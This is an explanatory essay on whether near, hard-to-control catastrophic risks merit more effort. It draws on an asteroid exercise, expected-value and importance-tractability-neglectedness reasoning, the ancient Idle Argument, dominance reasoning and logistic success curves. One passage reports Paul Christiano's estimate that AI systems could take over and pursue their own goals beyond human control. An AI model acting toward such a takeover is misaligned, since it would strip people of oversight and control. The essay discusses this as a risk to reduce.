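# Does a Catastrophic Risk Deserve More Effort When It Is Near and Seems Almost Impossible to Control?

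## What the question asks, and the case each side makes

Some catastrophic risks are near and seem almost impossible to control. Governments, charities and people choosing a career have to decide how much effort to give them, and can reach opposite answers from the same facts. Some hold that a grave danger with little time left deserves more work than anything else. Others hold that work on a lost cause achieves nothing, and that the effort would do more good elsewhere. Much of the recent argument is about artificial intelligence, but the question applies to any such risk, and an asteroid is a simpler example.

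In April 2021 space agencies and disaster planners rehearsed their response to a fictional asteroid named 2021 PDC. NASA (2021) described a scenario in which a telescope survey discovered the asteroid on 19 April and gave it a 1 in 20 chance of hitting Earth around 20 October. Further observations showed that the impact was certain. The European Space Agency's *Lessons learnt from simulated strike* (2021) reports that by 30 June, with less than four months left, the international group that advises on space missions had concluded that nobody could launch a spacecraft in time to deflect or disrupt the asteroid. In the scenario, it destroyed a region about 100 km wide near the German-Czech border.

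Whether the asteroid deserves more or less effort on 30 June depends partly on which outcome one is trying to prevent. More work on deflection looks pointless if the aim is to prevent the impact, but a great deal can still be done to prevent deaths, because people can leave the area. People who argue about "hopeless" problems often have different outcomes in mind.

### Urgency, severity, baseline risk and controllability

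A danger that is "near, grave and hard to stop" has several distinct properties. *Urgency* is how soon the catastrophe, or the last chance to prevent it, will come. *Severity* is how much would be lost. *Baseline risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens if you do nothing extra, and the *survival chance* is one minus the baseline risk. *Controllability* is how much the available effort can lower the probability of catastrophe. A *near-uncontrollable risk* is one that this effort seems able to reduce only slightly, if at all.

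Each can change while the others stay the same. In the exercise, severity was still uncertain when the impact date was fixed and no mission was possible. New measurements left the asteroid's diameter anywhere between 30 and 500 m, and even for an average size of 136 m, ESA's *Deep fake impact* (2021) estimated that anywhere from zero to 6.6 million people would be affected. The baseline risk had earlier risen from 5% to 100% without any change in the date or the asteroid itself. Controllability could also have been different on its own. If a spacecraft able to break up the asteroid had been on a launch pad all along, the date, the odds without a launch and the possible damage would have been the same, but the danger would have been easy to stop.

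Ice sheets illustrate the case for urgency. In *Climate tipping points*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues warn that future generations may already be committed to roughly ten metres of sea-level rise. The same rise could take ten thousand years at 1.5°C of warming but less than a thousand above 2°C.

The last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster itself. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, made this point in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He dates an existential catastrophe (the permanent loss of humanity's potential) to the moment when nobody can prevent it any longer, even if people die much later. By that standard, the deadline for deflecting 2021 PDC had passed before anyone discovered it. ESA notes that a more sensitive survey in 2014 would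 almost certainly have spotted the asteroid on an earlier orbit. With seven years' warning, a spacecraft could have nudged it off course.

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century already includes his expectation that people will respond to the danger. He puts the figure at about 1 in 3 if the world carries on mostly ignoring it, though he admits that "business as usual" is hard to define. Only the higher figure is a baseline risk. Anyone who cites the lower one as a reason to relax is relying on efforts that have not happened yet.

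Lenton and colleagues combine most of these quantities in a formula for an emergency:

emergency = probability × damage × (reaction time ÷ time left to intervene)

Lenton and colleagues call the last ratio urgency, which is a narrower sense than the one above because it also depends on how fast people can respond. When the ratio exceeds 1, control is lost. They suspect this may already have happened for some climate tipping points, because the time left to intervene may have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take 30 years at best. But as the time left approaches zero, the emergency in the formula grows without limit, even though prevention is becoming impossible. So the formula measures how alarming a situation is, not how much good more effort would do. Lenton and colleagues still call for action, arguing that people may retain some control over how fast the damage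 accumulates.

### The value of effort

Judging how much good an effort would do requires its *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For a single catastrophe, this sum reduces to a short rule.

value of effort = (difference made × loss averted) − opportunity cost

The *difference made* by an effort is how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. The *opportunity cost* is the value of the best other use of the same effort. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people and a project lowers its probability from 90% to 89.9%. The difference made is 0.1 percentage points, so the project saves 1,000 lives in expectation. The project is worth doing if the same money would save 600 lives elsewhere, but not if it would save 3,000.

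A project that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% would also save 1,000 lives. The rule includes neither baseline risk nor urgency. Both can still matter a great deal, but only by changing the factors it does include: how much difference the effort makes, how much there is to lose, or what else the effort could achieve.

"Deserves more effort" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that society should invest more in total or that the next person to join would accomplish more. Robert Wiblin (2017), in *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it*, describes two people who disagree about a risk. Person A thinks each of the first hundred workers would be very useful, but the 101st would have nothing left to do. Person B thinks each new worker would achieve a tenth as much, but the 101st would be almost as useful as the first. B, who thinks the problem is harder, may want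 society to invest some 10,000 times as much as A does, while seeing less reason for any one person to join.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare many problems rarely know the difference made directly, so they estimate it in pieces. The usual method is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 while choosing causes for a charitable funder, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to *ITN framework*, a wiki entry of the Effective Altruism Forum. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, has three parts:

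- *Importance* is the good that solving the problem would do.
- *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. In practice one asks what share a doubling of effort would solve.
- *Neglectedness* is how little effort the problem already receives. The less there is, the larger the proportional increase that one extra person or dollar brings.

The parts multiply because the units cancel:

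(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % more effort) × (% more effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

Suppose 100 people work on a problem, solving it would save 10 million years of healthy life, and doubling the effort would solve 1% of it. One more person increases the effort by 1%, which solves about 0.01% of the problem and saves about 1,000 healthy years. If only ten people worked on it, one more would save about 10,000. Because the factors multiply, great neglect can make up for low tractability unless tractability is zero, in which case extra effort saves nothing.

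But the factors are not independent when a problem looks hopeless. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. It causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its causes, partly because many scientists believe ageing is very hard to solve. That belief raises the estimate by contributing to neglect, but also lowers it by making the problem look less solvable. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, and leaves open whether the other advantages of work on ageing outweigh its difficulty. The framework also suits problems where extra effort has diminishing returns, which is not true of every problem.

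### The two arguments

The case for more effort goes like this.

1. The loss would be so large that even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal.
2. Time is short. This work must happen now or never, while many other good causes can wait.
3. Despair keeps people away, so few are working on the problem.
4. When few people work on a problem, each addition counts for more, because the best opportunities are still open.
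5. Effort can still lower the probability by some amount.
6. Therefore the next unit of effort does more good here than it would elsewhere.

Advocates often leave the fifth premise unstated, but the argument fails without it. If effort makes no difference to the probability of the catastrophe, its expected benefit is zero, however large the loss.

For example, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of an AI takeover in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He put the chance of one within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and said that people should be working incredibly hard to avoid it (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds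 of letting people control a superintelligence, according to an interview published the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

That is *pessimism*, the view that the bad outcome is very likely, and it leaves open how much difference effort could make. "Less than even odds" could mean 40% or 1%, and the value of working on such an approach would differ enormously between the two. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, to reduce the risk, Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft, which he expects to take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, and he admits that few people share his view. A critic who thinks his cause is hopeless has to argue, on grounds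 other than the size of the risk, that such agreement won't come or that a pause wouldn't help.

The case for less effort starts from the basic rule.

1. Effort is worth only the difference it makes, however large the risk.
2. The available effort barely changes the probability of this catastrophe.
3. The loss, though great, is not great enough to make up for so small a difference.
4. The same effort would achieve more on another problem.
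5. Therefore it should go there.

On this argument, effort makes some difference, but too little to be worth the effort. That is different from *fatalism*, the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Asteroid research has followed something like this reasoning. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the deflection methods under discussion would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction: one 10 km across has a thousand times the mass of one 1 km across, and is that much harder to push. He doesn't blame the engineers for concentrating on smaller asteroids, which they have some hope of moving and which hit Earth far more often. He still wants astronomers to spend some time looking for radically new approaches to large comets, which look very difficult both to detect and to deflect.

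### Ord's claim that the level of risk does not matter

In the same interview, Ord argued that reducing existential risk is worthwhile whether the risk is high or low, a claim that bears on both arguments. Wiblin, one of the interviewers, found the reasoning satisfying, but his colleague Arden Koehler found it suspicious.

Ord starts from a deliberately simple model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction and people can reduce the risk only in their own century. At 1% per century humanity lasts 100 centuries on average, and at 50% it lasts two. The riskier world has 50 times as much risk to remove, but the future one saves is a fiftieth of the size, so the two effects cancel. If the risk is *r* and a century is worth *v*, the expected future is worth *v*/*r*. Removing this century's risk saves that future with probability *r*, so the expected gain is *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*,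 or one century's worth of value at any level of risk. In this model, work on existential risk is very important but not overwhelmingly so, and in Ord's words this is true "regardless of how much risk there is".

Ord then changes the assumptions. If people could halve the risk in every future century as well as this one, the safer world would gain more. Its expected future would grow from 100 centuries to 200, while the riskier world's would grow from two to four. If instead the risk is high now and will fall later, reducing it is more valuable the higher it is today. Ord thinks this last assumption is probably right.

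The cancellation depends on comparing equal fractions, such as halving a large risk and halving a small one. Ord guesses that these are about equally difficult, except when a risk is as high as 99.999%, which might mean that the catastrophe is "overdetermined" and harder to prevent. He suggests measuring progress in something like *log odds*, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because large absolute changes are difficult near 0% and near 100%. The exception for very high risks matters here because someone who calls a risk nearly uncontrollable is denying that anyone can halve it. Ord's model is therefore an argument against dismissing a risk merely because it is low or prioritizing it merely because it is high, but not against the claim that effort will achieve almost nothing.

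*Existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes a different argument to Ord, that a high risk is worth working on because it is likely to be neglected. His model does not include neglect, so this is a separate premise that needs its own defence.

### The premises in dispute

Both sides can accept the basic rule and still disagree about nearly everything they put into it. They disagree about how much difference effort makes once a risk is very high, and about whether anyone knows enough to say that the difference is tiny. Some see an empty field as a missed opportunity, while others think people were right to stay away. A close deadline might make work done now more valuable, or it might mean the work comes too late. The sides can also disagree about whether the size of a loss makes up for having only a tiny effect on the risk, and whether averting one catastrophe is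 worth as much when *background risk*, the other dangers that remain afterwards, may destroy what was saved. Each side also makes assumptions about whether other people will join in and whether they have something better to do.

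## The argument that effort is pointless because the outcome is fixed

The case for more effort depends on the premise that effort can still lower the probability of catastrophe. Fatalists deny this, and their oldest argument applies to every outcome. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, or Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero, the Roman statesman, recorded it in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum publishes online in Latin and English. His example is a sick person deciding whether to call a doctor.

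1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether you call a doctor or not.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether you call a doctor or not.
3. It is your fate either to recover or not to recover.
4. Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works equally well without the word "fate". If it has been true from all eternity that you will recover, then you will recover with or without a doctor, and if it has been false, you won't recover either way. The argument can therefore appeal to people who don't believe in destiny but think that statements about the future are already true or false. The same four steps, with a nuclear war in place of the illness and a treaty in place of the doctor, lead to the conclusion that negotiating is pointless.

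Origen answered this argument with a parody in *Contra Celsum*, his third-century defence of Christianity: you are fated either to have children or not to have them, so there is no point in having sex. The parody follows the same steps as the original and reaches an absurd conclusion, which shows that the reasoning is faulty but not which step is wrong.

### Chrysippus's reply

The Idle Argument threatened the Stoics most, because they believed that an unbroken chain of causes fixes everything that happens. Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC, replied that only some events will happen whatever a person does. His example, as Cicero reports it, is the day of Socrates' death, which is fated however Socrates acts. Other events are *co-fated*, meaning that fate includes both the outcome and the acts that bring it about. If Laius is going to have a son, he is also going to sleep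 with a woman, so it makes no sense to say that he will have the son whether or not he does. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he is also going to have an opponent. Recovery can also be co-fated with calling a doctor, so the first step of the argument is false.

Bailly's *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of university course notes on Stoicism, gives another example, from the Christian writer Eusebius. Suppose a boxer is fated to leave the ring without taking a punch. He would still be a fool to lower his guard, because his guard is why no punch will land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* makes the same point about illness. Even if past causes guarantee that you will recover, it can still be true that you would die if you didn't seek treatment.

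Scholars disagree about whether this answers the objection. Brennan, the modern critic whose chapter Bailly's notes discuss, thinks it doesn't, because people almost never know that a particular act is necessary for a later result. Milo can't wrestle without an opponent, but patients sometimes recover without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, accepts that the doctor example differs from Chrysippus's others in this way. But she follows the historian Susanne Bobzien in reading Chrysippus more broadly, so that an outcome is co-fated with all the causes it depends on in the particular case, even if other patients recover without them.

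Brennan also compares a person bound by fate to someone trapped in a rocket heading for the sun. Learning that the rocket will cross the orbit of Venus and then the orbit of Mercury doesn't help the passenger, since each event is as inescapable as the one before. Bailly replies that people in real life don't know that they are in such a rocket. Brennan also assumes the helplessness that needs to be proved, because the passenger can't steer the rocket, whereas calling a doctor may well change whether a patient lives.

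Soto (2024), in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, objects instead that Chrysippus explains how events are connected, but not why someone who believes in fate would feel moved to act. Cicero reports a related worry from Carneades, an ancient sceptic, that if a web of earlier causes necessitates everything, then nothing is in our power. These are serious questions about motivation and freedom, but they don't bear on whether the doctor is any use. Chrysippus shows that an outcome can be fixed and still depend on what people do, but whether a particular recovery depends on a doctor is a matter of medical evidence.

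### The air raid

The British philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in *Bringing About the Past* (1964) that the same reasoning was very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. In his example, the siren sounds and someone sets off for the shelter. A fatalist objects that a bomb is either going to kill the person or not. If it is, precautions won't work, and if it isn't, they aren't needed. Some people applied this to individual bombs, saying that a bomb either had your number on it or didn't, and that hiding from it was pointless either way.

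One reply is that statements about the future are not yet true or false. Aristotle gave this reply, on the most common reading of his discussion of whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Dummett thinks it does not help much, because the fatalist can start again from the claim that "You will be killed in this raid" is going to *become* either true or false. The rest of the argument then works as before.

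Dummett instead attacks the step from "You will not be killed" to "Your precautions are superfluous". The fatalist makes that step through an intermediate claim, "If you take no precautions, you will not be killed." Dummett grants this claim on a loose sense of "if", in which it follows simply from the fact that you will survive. But in that sense, "If you take no precautions, you will be killed" can also be true. Together, the two claims imply only that you will take precautions. So a person who goes to the shelter and survives may owe their life to it, even though the fatalist's claim is true of them.

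The fatalist's argument also fails on a stricter reading of "if". Suppose "If you take no precautions, you will not be killed" means that you would survive even if you stayed outside the shelter. If that were true, the shelter would be unnecessary, but it doesn't follow from the fact that you will survive, since you may survive only because you went in. The argument looks sound because it uses the loose sense of "if" to derive the sentence and the strict sense to conclude that precautions are pointless.

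### Dominance reasoning and its missing premise

The fatalist can also argue by comparing two options. In *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, Bledin imagines the siren interrupting your supper. If you are going to be killed, finishing your meal is better than spending your last minutes trudging outside. Finishing it is also better if you are not going to be killed, so the fatalist concludes that you are better off staying where you are.

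Decision theorists call this *dominance reasoning*. One option dominates another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. Choosing the dominant option seems obviously right, and it often is. Suppose two tickets are bets on the same coin toss, and one pays more than the other whether the coin lands heads or tails. You can choose the better ticket without knowing the odds, because your choice doesn't affect the coin.

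In *The Logic of Decision* (second edition, 1983), the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed what goes wrong in other cases. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) works through his example, an argument for nuclear disarmament. There will either be a war or not, and the country is better off without nuclear weapons either way, so it should disarm. With invented values, the choice might look like this:

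| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −80 | 10 |

Disarming is better than keeping the weapons by 20 points in war and by 10 in peace. If the chance of war is 10% whatever the country does, disarming is worth 1 point on average and keeping the weapons is worth −10, so the argument is right. But if the weapons deter attack, and disarming would raise the chance of war to 50%, disarming is worth −35 on average and keeping the weapons is still worth −10. Disarming is then the worse choice, even though it scores higher in each column, because it makes war more likely.

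Jeffrey concluded that dominance reasoning needs an extra premise: the probability of each state must be the same whichever act one chooses. He was not arguing for nuclear weapons. He pointed out that a supporter of disarmament could accept that weapons deter attack and argue that they also make accidental war more likely, so that the two effects cancel. That would supply the missing premise, but it needs a separate argument because the values in the table don't establish it.

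The air raid argument lacks the same premise, because the probabilities of "killed" and "not killed" depend on whether you take shelter. Bledin avoids this by dividing the possibilities differently: a large bomb nearby, which kills you even in the shelter; a small bomb, which kills you only if you stay at home; or no bomb. These states are independent of your choice, since going to the shelter has no effect on what the aircraft drop. But staying at home no longer dominates, because the shelter saves your life if the bomb is small.

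Bledin gives each of the three states a probability of one third. Survival is worth 100 points, death is worth −100, and going to the shelter subtracts 1. The average value of sheltering is (−101 + 99 + 99) ÷ 3, about 32. The average value of staying is (−100 − 100 + 100) ÷ 3, about −33. Sheltering gains 199 points in the state where it prevents death, though the fatalist is right that it wastes a point in the other two.

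Bledin uses an example to show that some claims can be true in each of two cases, one of which must hold, and still not be true overall. Many people feel that this is impossible. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and one grey one, while Grandma Pearl has two grey cats and one orange one. One of the six cats is missing, and each is equally likely to be the one. If Rose lost a cat, it is probably orange, and if Pearl lost a cat, it is probably grey. So in either case the two colours are not equally likely. But they are equally likely for someone who doesn't know whose cat is missing, since three of the six cats are orange and three are grey. What is likely depends on what one knows, and so does the best choice. The fatalist works out the best choice for someone who already knows whether they will die, and then gives that advice to someone who doesn't.

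### The doctor in numbers

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovery with treatment and a 20% chance without it. Recovery is worth 100 points, and calling the doctor subtracts 1 point.

| | Value if you recover | Value if you don't | Chance of recovery | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 99 | −1 | 90% | 89 |
| Don't call | 100 | 0 | 20% | 20 |

The fatalist compares only the values within each column, where not calling is always better by 1 point. This in effect assumes that the chance of recovery is the same in both rows. If that chance is *p*, calling is worth 100*p* − 1 and not calling is worth 100*p*, so calling the doctor always seems to waste 1 point. With the true chances, calling raises the chance of recovery by 70 percentage points. That is worth 70 points, so calling is better by 69 points after subtracting 1 for the doctor. With the same 1-point deduction,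 treatment is worth having if it raises the chance of recovery by more than 1 percentage point.

If treatment never harms anyone who would have recovered without it, then 20 of 100 such patients will recover whether or not they see a doctor, 10 will die either way, and 70 will recover only if they see one. The fatalist's premises fit the 30 for whom a doctor is unnecessary or useless, but nobody knows in advance which patients they are. Chrysippus could say that recovery is co-fated with treatment for the other 70. This also answers Brennan's objection that a doctor is rarely known to be necessary, because patients only need a good enough chance of being among the 70 to have a reason to see one.

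The two chances of recovery have to describe what treatment does, not just which patients ask for it. If the sickest people are the most likely to call a doctor, hospital records might show more deaths among those who called, even though the doctor saved many of them. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) explains that Jeffrey developed his theory for situations where states depend on acts, but wanted to avoid the notion of cause. Without that notion, it is hard to say what to do when an act is evidence of a state but has no effect on it.

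Brennan compares Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle, with the Idle Argument. Scientists who predict people's choices almost perfectly let you take either a closed box alone or the box and an extra $1,000. They have already put $1,000,000 in the box if they predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if they predicted that you would take both. People who take only the box nearly always get the $1,000,000. Yet the money is already in the box or it isn't when you choose, so taking the extra $1,000 can't make it disappear.

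Brennan compares fate to the scientists and being lazy to taking the extra $1,000. Philosophers who would take the money rely on dominance reasoning, which they consider valid as long as the choice doesn't *cause* the state, even if the choice is strong evidence of that state. But this doesn't help the fatalist in the case of the doctor, because the doctor starts work after you call and causes the recovery, whereas the scientists have finished their work before you choose.

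### When the fatalist is right

The fatalist is right about an outcome exactly when its probability is the same under every available act. Jeffrey's missing premise is then true, dominance reasoning is valid, and the best act is the one that takes the least effort. If a patient had a 20% chance of recovery with or without a doctor, paying a doctor would not improve that chance. Showing that the chance is the same either way takes empirical evidence, of the kind that medical trials or the physics of rockets can provide. The fatalist's argument can't show this for a particular illness, because it applies equally to every illness.

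The claim that no available act can change the outcome also has to be about a particular outcome. In the asteroid exercise, the impact became unavoidable, but the number of deaths could still be changed. The claim has to cover combinations of acts, too. If two drugs each do nothing alone but cure a disease together, a doctor who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that nothing works. Similarly, a fatalist who has shown that several measures each fail still has to rule out using them together.

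The condition can hold even when the outcome is uncertain. Dummett imagines a father who hears on the radio that a ship sank in the Atlantic two hours ago, leaving a few survivors. His son was on board, and he prays that the son did not drown. Dummett's paper is mostly about whether such a prayer is absurd, and he thinks the usual argument for calling it absurd contains the same mistake as the argument against air-raid shelters. But if nothing done now affects what has already happened, as people ordinarily assume, the son may have a 10% chance of being alive and the father cannot raise that chance.

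Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient follower of Aristotle, argued that if you are unsure whether the fatalist is right, it is safer not to believe in fate. If fate rules everything, you lose nothing by wrongly believing that your acts are up to you, because you could not have acted differently. But if you wrongly believe in fate when your acts are up to you, you may become lazy and leave important things undone. Hildebrandt considers this argument more successful than Alexander's other objections to the Stoics.

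Alexander's argument is about fate in general. Someone who doubts that a particular treatment works does have something to lose by trying it. In the example above, though, a treatment that works is worth 70 points and trying it subtracts 1, so the patient should call the doctor unless they are more than about 98.6% sure that the treatment does nothing.

### Fatalism, determinism and pessimism

*Determinism* is the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what people choose. Both ancient and modern writers have confused it with fatalism. Soto cites a distinction between two meanings of "fatalism". It can mean that whatever happens had to happen, or that the outcome will come about regardless of what happens in the meantime. Only the second makes effort pointless, and determinism does not imply it. If causes fix that a patient will call a doctor and that the doctor will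 cure her, then her recovery had to happen, but it still depended on the call. Someone who knew every cause might even say that she had a 100% chance of recovery with treatment and no chance without it, in which case treatment makes the largest possible difference even though everything is determined.

Epicurus thought that determinism would leave people powerless, and proposed that atoms sometimes swerve without a cause. He also denied that statements about the future are already true or false, because he feared this would make the future inevitable. Carneades thought such statements could be true without making the future inevitable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, "You will recover" is true because you will recover, and its truth doesn't cause the recovery. Origen similarly argued that a prophecy doesn't make an event happen, and that the prophet foretells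 the event because it is going to happen. A prediction of disaster can therefore be correct even if people could have prevented the disaster.

To judge whether an effort is worthwhile, we need to know the risk both with and without it. *Pessimism* gives only the risk without it. If a disease kills 99% of untreated patients and a drug reduces this to 5%, the drug is extremely valuable even though the outlook without it is terrible. If another disease kills 1% of patients whatever anyone does, the outlook is good, but a fatalist would be right that trying to reduce the death rate is pointless.

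A forecast of 99% may already allow for people's response, as Ord's 1 in 6 does, so it may not be a baseline risk. Two forecasters could then agree on 99% and disagree almost completely about what effort can do. One might believe that a serious effort would certainly prevent the catastrophe, but that there is only a 1% chance that anyone will make it. She would put the risk at 99% while thinking that people have complete control over it. The other might be sure that people will make the effort, and still put the risk at 99%. He would think that the effort lowers the risk by at most one percentage point, since the risk without it can't exceed 100%.

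Some warnings state the condition they depend on. In the play by Euripides that Origen quotes, the oracle tells Laius that *if* he has a son, the son will kill him. Origen points out that Laius could have chosen not to have one, since the oracle would not have commanded something impossible. Christiano's odds of an AI takeover are also conditional, because they assume that development continues as fast as possible. Repeating the odds without that condition makes the danger sound fixed, when the warning was about what would happen if people did not change course.

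## How the value of extra effort changes as the risk rises

A high baseline risk can be a reason to work on a danger or to leave it alone, depending on how effort changes the risk. Suppose a month of work removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. Then a nearly certain catastrophe is the best one to work on, because it has the most risk to remove. But if a month of work raises the chance of survival by a tenth of its current value, a nearly certain catastrophe is the worst one to work on, because that chance is already close to zero and a tenth of it adds very little.

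### What a unit of effort might buy

The table shows how many percentage points one unit of effort takes off the risk under four assumptions.

| One unit of effort | Baseline risk 10% | Baseline risk 50% | Baseline risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| removes one percentage point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| removes a tenth of the risk | 1 | 5 | 9.9 |
| raises the survival chance by a tenth | 9 | 5 | 0.1 |
| adds 0.1 to the log odds | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

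The last row uses natural logarithms, so adding 0.1 to the log odds multiplies the odds of survival by about 1.105. At a baseline risk of 99%, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 1.1:99.

The largest figure in the right-hand column is about a hundred times the smallest. Each of the four assumptions fits a different kind of danger.

A search is the simplest case in which each extra person lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose a bomb is in one of 100 lockers, and each searcher has time to open one. Ten searchers leave a 90% chance that the bomb goes off, and ninety leave a 10% chance. Either way, one more searcher lowers the chance by one percentage point, so the level of risk is irrelevant to whether to join. Evacuation can work the same way. In the asteroid exercise, a bus with fifty seats would have taken fifty people out of danger whether most of the region had already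 left or nobody had.

When any one of several safeguards could stop a danger, extra effort removes a share of the remaining risk. If a single missile is heading for a city and each interceptor has an independent one in ten chance of destroying it, the first interceptor cuts the risk from 100% to 90%, and the second cuts it to 81%. An interceptor therefore reduces the risk most when the missile would otherwise almost certainly get through.

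Now suppose seven missiles are coming and the city survives only if the defenders stop them all. If they have a 52% chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping all seven is about 1%. Improving the defence against one missile by a tenth, from 52% to about 57%, also raises the chance of stopping all seven by a tenth, to about 1.1%. The gain is small because one of the other six missiles will probably destroy the city anyway. The same pattern applies to other dangers that people escape only if many things go right. To deflect an asteroid, for example, somebody has to spot it in time, launch a spacecraft and hit the target. The pattern ends when the chance of survival is already high, because a 95% chance can't rise by a tenth.

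Log odds suit problems where the work has to reach some standard and luck decides the close cases. Take an exam with a pass mark of 60. On the day, a student may score above or below the mark she expects, and suppose that this variation follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails. Her log odds of passing are then

log odds = (expected mark − pass mark) ÷ spread

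With a spread of 5, a student who expects a mark of 60 has a 50% chance of passing, and a student who expects 37 has a 1% chance. Extra study that raises the expected mark by half a mark adds 0.1 to each student's log odds of passing. It raises the first student's chance from 50% to 52.5% and the second student's from 1% to 1.1%.

This last pattern resembles the missile cases when the risk is very high or very low. When the survival chance is tiny, adding 0.1 to the log odds of survival raises that chance by about a tenth of its value, as with the seven missiles. When the risk is small, the same addition removes about a tenth of the risk, as with the single missile. Log odds are therefore a reasonable default assumption for someone who doesn't know the structure of a danger, but they badly understate what effort can do at 99% risk if one good safeguard could stop the danger.

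### The logistic success curve

If each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log odds of survival, a graph of the survival chance against effort is a logistic curve. It has the shape of a stretched S, nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top.

To find its slope, write *s* for the survival chance and *x* for the log odds. By definition,

*x* = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

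Solving for *s* gives

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

and differentiating gives

d*s*/d*x* = *e*^(−*x*) ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))² = *s*(1 − *s*)

The last step works because 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) equals *s* and *e*^(−*x*) ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) equals 1 − *s*. If each unit of effort adds *k* to the log odds, the survival chance rises by about *k* × *s*(1 − *s*) per unit.

That product is largest at a survival chance of 50%, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%, so a small effort does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at 1%, and about 250 times as much as at 0.1%. A small effort also achieves as little when survival is 99% likely as when it is 1% likely.

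The figure of 25 depends on the shape of the curve. If the exam marks followed an ordinary bell curve, the slope at 1% would be about 15 times lower than at 50%, and the slope at 0.1% about 120 times lower. Both curves are flat near the bottom, and the evidence about a real danger will rarely be good enough to show which one applies. The calculation also treats the 1% as known, and uncertainty about how hard the problem is can change the result.

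MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* applies this reasoning to a project that looks hopeless. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of advanced AI, but this dialogue is about a company that wants to send drones to poor countries to buy and sell goods. Amber, an investor, worries that thieves will trick the drones into handing over money. Mr. Topaz, the head of the project, doesn't take the worry seriously. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, and pleads that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

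Coral replies that Amber can't assume hard work will add ten percentage points, because effort multiplies the odds of success. She puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000:1. If she is tactful and Topaz listens to a few tips, she might improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1, but the chance of success would still be 0.0% to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. If the project had started with a 15% chance, she says, looking for ways to raise that to 30% or 80% could make a lot of sense.

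By her numbers, the gain from a fivefold improvement in the odds depends heavily on the starting chance. It would lift a 15% chance to about 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points. For Topaz, it would add 0.0004 points, about 80,000 times less. Topaz would need more than seven fivefold improvements in a row to reach Amber's 10%.

But Coral's conclusion depends more on the million-to-one odds than on the curve, and those odds are her guess after hearing Amber describe Topaz, whom Coral has never met. At odds of 100:1 against, the same tips would add almost four percentage points. Coral bases her guess on her view that people who need prompting to worry about security can't build secure systems, and that nobody can add security at the end. Those reasons apply only to a project under Topaz. Coral suggests that Amber could try to get a different drone project started under someone with the right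 skills, though she thinks that would be very hard too. Amber's goal could therefore succeed even if Topaz's project, which Coral calls hopeless, fails.

### When a large effort does more than its parts suggest

When the chance of survival is below 50%, the logistic curve gets steeper as that chance rises, so each unit of effort achieves more than the one before. Economists call this *increasing returns*. Above 50% the curve flattens and returns are *diminishing*, meaning each further unit achieves less.

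Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, the chance of survival is 1%, and each unit of effort adds 0.1 to the log odds of survival. The same unit would save 3,000 lives if spent on something else.

| Units of effort | Survival chance | Lives saved in expectation | Lives saved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1,040 | 3,000 |
| 21 | 7.6% | 66,000 | 63,000 |
| 46 | 50% | 491,000 | 138,000 |

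One unit of effort on its own saves fewer lives here than it would elsewhere. If 46 people each consider contributing one unit and assume that nobody else will, each will conclude that they should work on something else. Their separate estimates add up to about 48,000 lives saved, but together they would save ten times as many, which is more than three times as many as they could save elsewhere.

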